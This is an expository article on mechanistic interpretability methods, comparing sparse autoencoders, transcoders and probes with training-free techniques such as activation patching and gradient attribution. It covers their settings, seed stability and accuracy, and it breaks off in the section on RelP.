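# Interpretability methods with and without additional training: sensitivity to settings, instability across seeds, and performance on practical tasks

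## What counts as training in an interpretability method

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability focuses on the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and on what they represent and do. Some of its methods train a second network on these activations. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Other methods leave the studied network unchanged and train no second network. These are often called "training-free". The label covers methods that use only the network's own weights, activations and gradients, as well as methods that add an average or a simple statistical fit.

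### Layers, neurons and directions

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving out a normalisation step, one layer computes

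h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

This running sum is called the residual stream. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

The classic MLP is MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ maps the vector into a larger space, σ acts on each coordinate separately, and W₂, the down-projection, maps the result back. One common choice of σ is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A neuron is one coordinate of σ(W₁h′ + b₁).

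An activation with d coordinates is a point in d-dimensional space, and any other vector with d coordinates defines a direction in that space. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man", for instance, gives a rough gender direction. Interpreting a direction means claiming both that activations extend far along it when some concept is present and that pushing an activation along it changes the model's output accordingly. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require both before they count a structure as the model's representation of a concept. They treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. One claim can also hold without the other. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) use the signs of single residual-stream coordinates to detect concepts,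 and the coordinates that worked for detection had almost nothing in common with those that worked for producing a concept in text (rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11).

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to start with neurons when choosing which directions to study. If we apply a random invertible matrix to a model's word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, although every coordinate now means something else. Single coordinates of a word vector therefore have no special status. This doesn't work in the MLP's hidden layer, because σ acts on each coordinate separately, which somewhat encourages concepts to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and note that it makes the alignment possible but doesn't ensure it.

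### Why researchers came to doubt single neurons

Individual neurons often don't align with single concepts. In a small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one such "polysemantic" neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction nearly at right angles to the rest. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect by training a tiny network to store five input variables in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each was active only rarely, it stored additional variables in overlapping directions, because rare variables seldom interfere with one another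 and the ReLU filters out some of the interference that remains. They left open how far this carries over to full-size networks.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, though nothing is in superposition. Polysemantic neurons are common, but they therefore don't establish superposition by themselves, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

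### Four levels of fitting

If neurons mix concepts, researchers need to find directions that separate them better, and methods differ in how much fitting this takes. Authors disagree about whether linear probes count as training-free. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) lists them among the lightweight, training-free techniques. Nalagatla and colleagues group them with the SAE instead, because researchers must refit probes for every new property, layer and model. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled concept, so both classifications are partly right. A more useful distinction is whether a method needs auxiliary training, meaning gradient-based training of a second model, such as an SAE, on the activations of the model under study. A training-free method needs none, but it may still average over data or fit a statistic.

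Methods at the bottom of the range fit nothing. For example, a researcher can run text through the model, record one neuron and look at which tokens make its activation large. Patching, the causal counterpart, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that includes the sentence openings "The parents", which should be followed by *are*, and "The parent", which should be followed by *is*. A researcher can run both, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the model's output shifts from *is* toward *are*. This requires only one pair of inputs and changes no weights. Computing a gradient through the frozen model also fits nothing. But when researchers average such gradient scores over 300 sentence pairs to choose neurons, as Arora and colleagues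 do, the method moves up a level because its outcome depends on the sample.

The next level consists of averages and fits with a closed-form solution. For the difference of means, a researcher collects activations from texts with a concept and from texts without it, averages each group to get m₊ and m₋, and takes u = (m₊ − m₋)/‖m₊ − m₋‖ as the concept's direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels and returns the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Each method gives the same result every time it runs on the same data, except that the sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary and two directions occasionally tie for variance.

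Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which activations have the least bell-shaped distribution. No formula gives these directions, so the common algorithm, FastICA, starts from a random guess and revises it until the directions stop changing. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted ICA to one million activations per layer from the small language model GPT-2, and under the strict stopping rule the fit converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation to the same length first raised that to 8. Although ICA trains no second network, it resembles training in that it starts randomly and may not converge. A linear probe is also fitted iteratively, but with ordinary regularisation its loss has a single minimum, so the starting point doesn't matter.

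Of these methods, the SAE involves the most training. It approximates an activation x as b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where b is a bias vector, the dᵢ are learned directions, and the fᵢ(x) measure how strongly each direction is active. For any given x, nearly all the fᵢ(x) are zero. A feature is a direction and the rule that computes its activity, and the dictionary is the full set of features. Gradient descent learns the bias, directions and rules from random starting weights. For an MLP layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations.

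One case falls outside this range because the extra training goes into the studied model itself. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero. The circuits they found, the small sets of components that produce a given behaviour, were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models of comparable loss. The explanation therefore applies to a specially built model, not the one already in use. To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained maps between it and a sparse model. Each map amounts to an SAE, so this approach again requires auxiliary training. Sparse activations don't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning. Even when Bricken and colleagues allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, they still found polysemantic neurons, for the reason in the arithmetic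 above.

### Seed, settings, data and usefulness

Knowing how much fitting a method does is only a start on knowing how far to trust it. "Reliable" can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own test:

- Seed sensitivity: keep the data and settings fixed, change only the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and compare the results.
- Setting sensitivity: change something the researcher chose, such as the dictionary size, a threshold or the number of components.
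- Data sensitivity: draw different text.
- Task performance: check whether the result helps with a job, such as detecting a concept or steering a model, more than the alternatives do.

PCA has no random start, so its results don't vary across seeds. ICA does have a random start, but it consistently beat PCA across three models when Liu and Han classified texts using a handful of components.

SAEs tend to fail in the opposite way, in that they can perform well and still contain features that a rerun would not find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and got substantially different dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility. The unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov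 and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features with a low chance of reappearing could still help to reconstruct activations, although the stable ones were easier to interpret.

The tests are also not independent of one another. The seed sensitivity of an SAE depends on its settings, so a figure for it means little without them. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the overlap in features between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and with more features allowed to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and a different architecture, found that seeds shared more than 90% of their features.

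Training-free methods such as ICA can also give different results on different runs. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) lists three causes: the random start, too few observations, and noise in the data. Only the random start depends on the seed. The instability may be modest in practice. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports high average stability across eight differently initialised fits for each pairing of dataset and model, although for one embedding model the result held in only seven of ten languages.

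The sign-based method of Nalagatla and colleagues has no random start, but it does use thresholds. A coordinate normally joins a concept's set only if its score is at least 0.75, and two discovered concepts merge when their token sets have a Jaccard index (overlap divided by union) of at least 0.90. The merging threshold determines how finely the catalogue divides concepts.

Balasubramanian and Feizi's method is sensitive to its data. It gives a language-model agent a searchable store of 26 million activations, each with its surrounding text, and the agent builds directions from what it retrieves, largely by averaging. The method at first did poorly on summaries of bills before the US Congress because the roughly 3,900 documents behind the store included little legal text. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed the problem. This case also shows how easily the tests can overlap. The added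 documents were a random subset of a larger corpus, so a new seed at that step would change the data, even if every later calculation were exact.

### The dispute over a second model

Critics of auxiliary training object to more than the resources it takes. Arora and colleagues point out that an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly and leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. Its features are also prone to splitting, where one concept is divided among several narrower features, and absorption, where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) raises what may be the most awkward problem. If an SAE has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, there is no way to tell from the SAE whether it missed the feature or the language model never represented the bridge as a distinct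 pattern. Balasubramanian and Feizi compare a trained dictionary to a lossy database, because it compresses one fixed collection of activations and anything absent from that collection stays missing until someone retrains the dictionary.

The case for training a second model rests on superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons. If a layer of 512 neurons represents several thousand concepts, neither the individual neurons nor PCA and ICA can give every concept its own direction, because they provide at most 512. A dictionary can do so because it may hold more directions than there are dimensions. However, working out thousands of feature strengths from 512 numbers has no unique answer in general, and becomes feasible only if we assume that few features are active at once. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms for this problem.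 They chose the SAE partly because it scales to very large datasets, and partly because they worried that stronger algorithms might recover structure that the language model itself cannot use.

The argument is strongest when researchers want an inventory of concepts they haven't thought of in advance. Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept can take a difference of means, which can point in any direction, however many concepts share the space. The argument also depends on superposition being as widespread as its proponents suppose, and Arora and colleagues give some reason to doubt its practical conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, they found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to account for nearly all of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, a circuit about as small as one built from SAE features. This result is still compatible with superposition,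 because a narrow task can run through a few neurons that each also respond to unrelated things.

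## How methods that train a second model work

Whether a second model is worth training depends partly on what its training rewards. A sparse autoencoder is rewarded for reconstructing each activation accurately and for using few features to do so. It receives no labels and, in its standard form, no information about how the language model later uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues used that information only after training, to check the features they had found.

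### One activation through a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which works out how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds the active features back together. For an activation x, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Encoder: give every feature a score zᵢ = eᵢ · x + cᵢ, where eᵢ is a learned vector and cᵢ a learned offset.
2. Sparsity rule: turn the scores into strengths fᵢ, most of which should be zero. The original rule is ReLU, so fᵢ = max(0, zᵢ).
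3. Decoder: rebuild the activation as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where the dᵢ are the dictionary directions and b is a bias.
4. Loss: compute L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for total feature strength at a price λ that the researcher sets.

Gradient descent then adjusts the encoder, the directions and the biases to lower the average loss over many activations.

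With all biases set to zero, a dictionary of three directions of length one, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), can rebuild the activation x = (3, 4) exactly as either 3d₁ + 4d₂ or 5d₃. Both have zero squared error, so the better solution is the one with the smaller penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so the solution with a single feature is better. An encoder with e₁ = (1, −1), e₂ = (−2, 1) and e₃ = (0.6, 0.8) produces this solution. Its scores are −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5, and the decoder returns 5d₃ = (3, 4).

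However, lowering the strength from 5 to 4.5 reduces the loss from 5 to 4.75. The SAE then rebuilds x as (2.7, 3.6), which adds a squared error of 0.25 but reduces the penalty by 0.5. This bias toward low strengths, called shrinkage, arises because the L1 penalty depends on how strong the features are as well as on how many are active.

Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the length of each dᵢ at one.

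### Other ways to enforce sparsity

Shrinkage is one reason for replacing ReLU and the L1 penalty. Another, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), is that a feature can have a low positive score even when it is absent. In the example above, the activation (3, 0) should need only d₁, but the encoder gives scores of 3, −6 and 1.8. ReLU keeps the 1.8, and the SAE reconstructs the activation as (4.08, 1.44). Subtracting 1.8 from the third score would remove the false positive but would also reduce the correct strength of 5 for (3, 4) to 3.2.

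JumpReLU avoids this trade-off by giving each feature its own threshold θᵢ. Scores above the threshold are unchanged, and scores below it become zero. With a threshold of 2 on the third feature, the 1.8 becomes zero and the 5 stays 5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with a direct penalty on L0, the number of active features.

A tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing for a given activation, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. But the average loss over all activations does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the scores that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. The width of the window is another setting, and the estimates are noisy if it is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

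TopK is a simpler method that keeps the k largest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. With k = 1, it handles both activations in the example correctly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* because it lets the researcher set L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. However, TopK gives every activation the same number of features, regardless of how much the activation contains.

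*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed this by keeping the n × k largest scores across a batch of n activations. Some activations then used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that an activation's features don't depend on what else is in the batch. On GPT-2, BatchTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than either TopK or JumpReLU. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the comparison with JumpReLU depended on the measure. BatchTopK again had the lower reconstruction error, but when its rebuilt activations were put back into the model, they preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU's only at k = 16, the smallest of three values.

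### Reconstruction error, dead features, splitting and absorption

No practical SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, and it is hard to judge from a percentage how much the remaining error matters. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and replaced the real activations with its reconstructions. The SAE preserved 98.2% of performance on a common measure that compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero. But the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The compute comparison is more informative, because setting activations to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well against it.

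The error can also contaminate experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to switch off the third feature in the example, where x = (3, 4) and the shrunken strength is 4.5. Decoding without that feature gives (0, 0), which removes the feature and also the (0.3, 0.4) that the SAE had failed to rebuild. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend keeping the two apart by adding only the change in the decoded features to the original activation:

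x′ = x + Σ (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ.

Here that gives (0.3, 0.4). Any effect on the model's output then comes from the edit alone, though the edited activation may still be unlike anything the model normally produces.

A dead feature is one that has stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and up to 90% of features died when they took no precautions. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient that could revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. Gao and colleagues instead started each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder direction and added a small loss term that trains dead features to predict the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of features were dead in their largest SAE.

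Feature splitting occurs when a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They consider this fairly harmless, since both features are easy to find. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are more worried. If "punctuation mark" splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a feature for the general category, which the language model may well use.

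Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined, one feature seems to detect words starting with "S" but does not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" activates instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

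Absorption incurs a lower sparsity penalty than using a separate feature for each property. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. Representing the word "short" with both takes two active features and a total strength of 2. One combined feature, pointing midway between them, reconstructs the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.4. The reconstruction is equally good, so the loss does not discourage the "starts with S" feature from staying inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

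Matryoshka SAEs change the loss to counter this. The researcher picks a series of increasing sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < m, and the SAE must rebuild each activation from its first m₁ features alone, from its first m₂ alone, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + an extra term against dead features,

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m features. An early "starts with S" feature can no longer leave "short" to a later one without raising the error of the smaller reconstruction. On synthetic data with known parent and child features, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE's parent features went silent when their children were active, while the Matryoshka version kept them on. It reconstructs slightly less accurately and adds the nested sizes as another setting. Nor does it settle the question of reproducibility: *Attribution-Guided Distillation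 of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation but doesn't show how the model computed it. This matters most around an MLP, where a feature before it can affect a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each of which may be on for one input and off for another. A researcher can measure the connection between two features on one sentence, but it may be different on the next.

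A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. It takes the input to an MLP and predicts that MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs with

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Because the transcoder stands in for the MLP, the direct effect of an earlier feature i on a later feature j at the same token becomes fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ). The strength fᵢ varies with the input. The product dᵢ · eⱼ does not, so researchers can read it from the weights without running any text.

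The same technique links features to the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2, the tokens with the strongest direct effect included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Eastern European surnames. Transcoder features seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 of each without knowing which were which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

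A cross-layer transcoder goes further. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. If f^ℓ′ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer ℓ′, the prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W^(ℓ′→ℓ) f^ℓ′, summed over all ℓ′ ≤ ℓ,

and training fits all layers jointly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, chose this design because one feature can do work that would otherwise need a copy at each layer, which makes the resulting circuits much simpler. They then replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the predictions of their largest cross-layer transcoder. The most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases, on a test that left out tokens the original model got wrong or found very easy.

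To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's error back and freeze the attention patterns, which makes the outputs match exactly. Because the match comes from this correction, it isn't evidence that the transcoder computes the answer the way the model does. They test that separately by perturbing features and checking whether the original model reacts as predicted. It generally does, with some exceptions. Per-layer transcoders are also still in use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a set of them for the Qwen-3 models, with 163,840 features each.

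### What the analyst has to choose

Before any of these methods produces a feature, someone has to make a series of choices, and each can alter the result.

- Layer and site: the residual stream holds everything earlier layers have added, while an MLP or attention output shows one component's contribution. The choice can also depend on the results. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the researchers trained dictionaries at three layers and reported the one that named the most concepts.
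- Dictionary size: *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that this is a setting and not an estimate of how many features the model has. Small dictionaries tend to give broad features, and large ones more splitting and more dead features. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the size of the activation in a medical imaging model, and settled on 16 as a compromise. A larger dictionary also reaches a low error more easily, so error alone is a poor guide.
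- Sparsity level: in the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, SAEs with few active features tended to miss words they should have caught, and those with many tended to fire on the wrong words. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) goes as far as to say that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. The same λ can also give very different sparsity at different layers, as the robotics researchers found.
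- Architecture: this determines how the features are shared out among activations, and whether strengths shrink. It can also affect how often features fire. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features active on over 10% of tokens than an earlier "gated" design, and those features were harder to interpret, although they made up a tiny share of the dictionary.
- Training data: concepts that are rare in the text may get no feature, and sampling more specialised text can help. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made features look sharper. Preparation matters too. In activations from a physical robot, a shared offset made up 88 to 95% of each vector's length, and with it in place no value of λ brought the SAE near the intended fifty active features.
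- Learning rate: if it is too high, training doesn't converge. Gao and colleagues found that the highest workable rate falls with the square root of dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large needs a rate half as high. Many researchers also vary the rate, or λ, during training, and raising λ gradually can reduce the number of dead features.
- Seed: this fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the data, and it can change which features end up in the dictionary.
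- Stopping point: researchers can train until the error stops falling or stop once more training is a poor use of compute. For GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to reach convergence grew roughly in proportion to n^0.6, where n is the number of features, so each doubling of the dictionary took about 1.5 times as many tokens. A dictionary that stops early may therefore differ from a larger or smaller one for reasons unrelated to size.

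These choices also interact. Enlarging the dictionary while keeping the learning rate and number of tokens fixed changes how well training converges as well as how many features are available.

### Supervised probes

When a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a probe needs far fewer decisions. The usual linear probe takes activations x with labels y, say 1 for words starting with "S" and 0 for the rest, and estimates the probability of a positive label as

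p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))).

The researcher fits the probe by finding the direction w and the offset b that make the labels most probable, often with a penalty on large weights, and then measures its accuracy on examples not used in fitting. Chanin and colleagues, for example, fitted their first-letter probes on 80% of the tokens and tested them on the other 20%.

When the target is a number instead of a category, a probe may not need iterative training. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, predicted how complex a passage was, on a scale from 0 to 10, from the activation at its last token. They used ridge regression, which has the exact solution w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy, where the rows of A are the activations and y holds the complexity scores. They still had to choose the penalty λ, which they did by testing seven values on held-out parts of the data. On a small model, the correlation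 between predicted and actual scores was 0.72, compared with 0.74 for a probe with a hidden layer. They then used the predicted score to set k for each passage in a TopK SAE.

Researchers also use probes to examine dictionaries. A k-sparse probe predicts a label from only k features or neurons, chosen for how well they predict it together. Chanin and colleagues found that a probe using two SAE features detected the letter "L" much better than a probe using one, which is how they identified the split between upper and lower case. A probe's success shows only that the activation contains the information, not that the model uses it.

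## How methods that use only the fixed model work

To find out whether a model uses the information in an activation, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the output. Activation patching does this, and several other methods use gradients to estimate its result with less compute. Other training-free methods leave the activations unchanged. The logit and Jacobian lenses use them to compute scores over the vocabulary, while the difference of means, PCA and ICA find directions in them.

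### Activation patching

Patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. Clean run: run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Corrupted run: run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
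3. Patched run: run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the clean run.
4. Comparison: measure how far the output has moved back toward "Paris".

A common measure is the logit difference, LD. This is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome", before the scores become probabilities. Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

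effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the effect is 3.5/7, or 0.5. Patching that one activation restores half of the preference for "Paris" that was lost in the corrupted run. Repeating the patched run for every component shows where the difference between the two prompts matters.

The direction of the swap affects which components the method finds. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the procedure above denoising, and the reverse, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, noising. Suppose that component C works only if it receives the right signal from both A and B. Restoring either one alone in the corrupted run changes nothing, because the other is still wrong, so denoising misses both. Corrupting either one in the clean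 run breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising finds A and B, and noising misses them. Real models have this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable certain attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, backup heads make up for about 70% of the lost effect, according to an estimate that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

The researcher also chooses the corrupted prompt. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It won't find components that determine that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

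Some researchers corrupt the first prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The effect of patching the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak almost disappeared with a replacement prompt. Across different experimental settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Noise also made one attention head in GPT-2 small look harmful to a task that earlier work had found it helps with. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it does not normally enter, and they recommend replacement prompts.

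The output measure can mislead as well. Adding 2 to a token's raw score (its logit) might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference. But the logit difference can also rise when a patch simply damages the model, because the corrupted model gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, and damage shrinks that gap.

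### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component and prompt pair. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small alone. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a single gradient calculation. Let a be an activation in the clean run, a + δ its value in the corrupted run, and M the output measure as a function of that activation. The exact effect of noising and its estimate are

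Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as at a. One clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass are enough to compute it for all components.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to connections and called it edge attribution patching, or EAP. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

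(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient at the input to v. They averaged the scores over prompt pairs and kept the k connections with the largest absolute values.

In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. But choosing the right connections evidently takes less precision than measuring their effects. EAP was still better on average than an older automated method, which actually patches each connection, at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

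Two small examples show how attribution patching can give the wrong estimate. Suppose M(a) = a², and the activation goes from 1 to 3. The exact effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, because it ignores that the curve steepens. Now suppose M(a) = max(0, a − 1), and the activation goes from 0 to 3. The exact effect is 2, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 0 is zero.

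Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, deal with errors of the first type by adding the next term of the Taylor series:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where the matrix H describes how the gradient itself changes. For M(a) = a², the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to exactly 8. It costs one more backward pass. Dividing the size of the extra term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, which researchers can use to pick out the components that need correcting. For max(0, a − 1), the extra term is also zero, so the correction doesn't help there.

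Zhang and Wang also looked at where the curvature comes from. Earlier fixes had focused on the nonlinearity at the patched component. In their measurements, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on local curvature made the estimates worse than no correction. On Llama 3.1 8B, splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82%.

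Integrated gradients handle the flat-slope problem by sampling the gradient at several points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for scoring the inputs of a network F. It compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and gives input i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average slope along the straight line between x and x′. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the flat-slope example, the slopes at 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0 average 0.6. Multiplying this average by the change of 3 gives 1.8, close to the true 2.

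EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, brings this into edge attribution patching:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m,

where z and z′ are now the input vectors of the two prompts. Each step blends the entire prompt, so m backward passes cover every connection. A variant blends the activations at one layer at a time and needs m passes per layer. Hanna and colleagues chose m = 5. With two steps, the circuit for one of three tasks failed to reproduce the model's behaviour, while three or more steps gave similar results.

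Averaging also allows output measures that fail with plain EAP, such as the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original ones, a popular choice. This divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and plain EAP gives every connection a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this by averaging gradients over blended prompts.

However, completeness does not make EAP-IG an accurate estimate of patching. Exact patching changes one connection and holds the rest of the prompt fixed, whereas EAP-IG takes its gradients while the entire prompt changes. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching on six tasks, always higher than EAP's, but its average error was not consistently lower than EAP's. Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on all but one task. The improvement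 may therefore come more from using gradients from more than one prompt than from approximating the integral closely.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, gets by with a single backward pass and changes the rules for computing it. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ, so that the score is δ · ρ. The model runs forward as usual. On the way back, the researcher treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants:

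- Normalisation: the model divides a vector by a measure of its size, and RelP freezes the divisor.
- Activation function: SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is x × g(x) with g(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and RelP freezes g(x).
- Attention: each output is a weighted sum over token positions, and RelP freezes the weights.
- Gates: many recent MLPs multiply two computed quantities together, and RelP halves the gradient that flows back to each.

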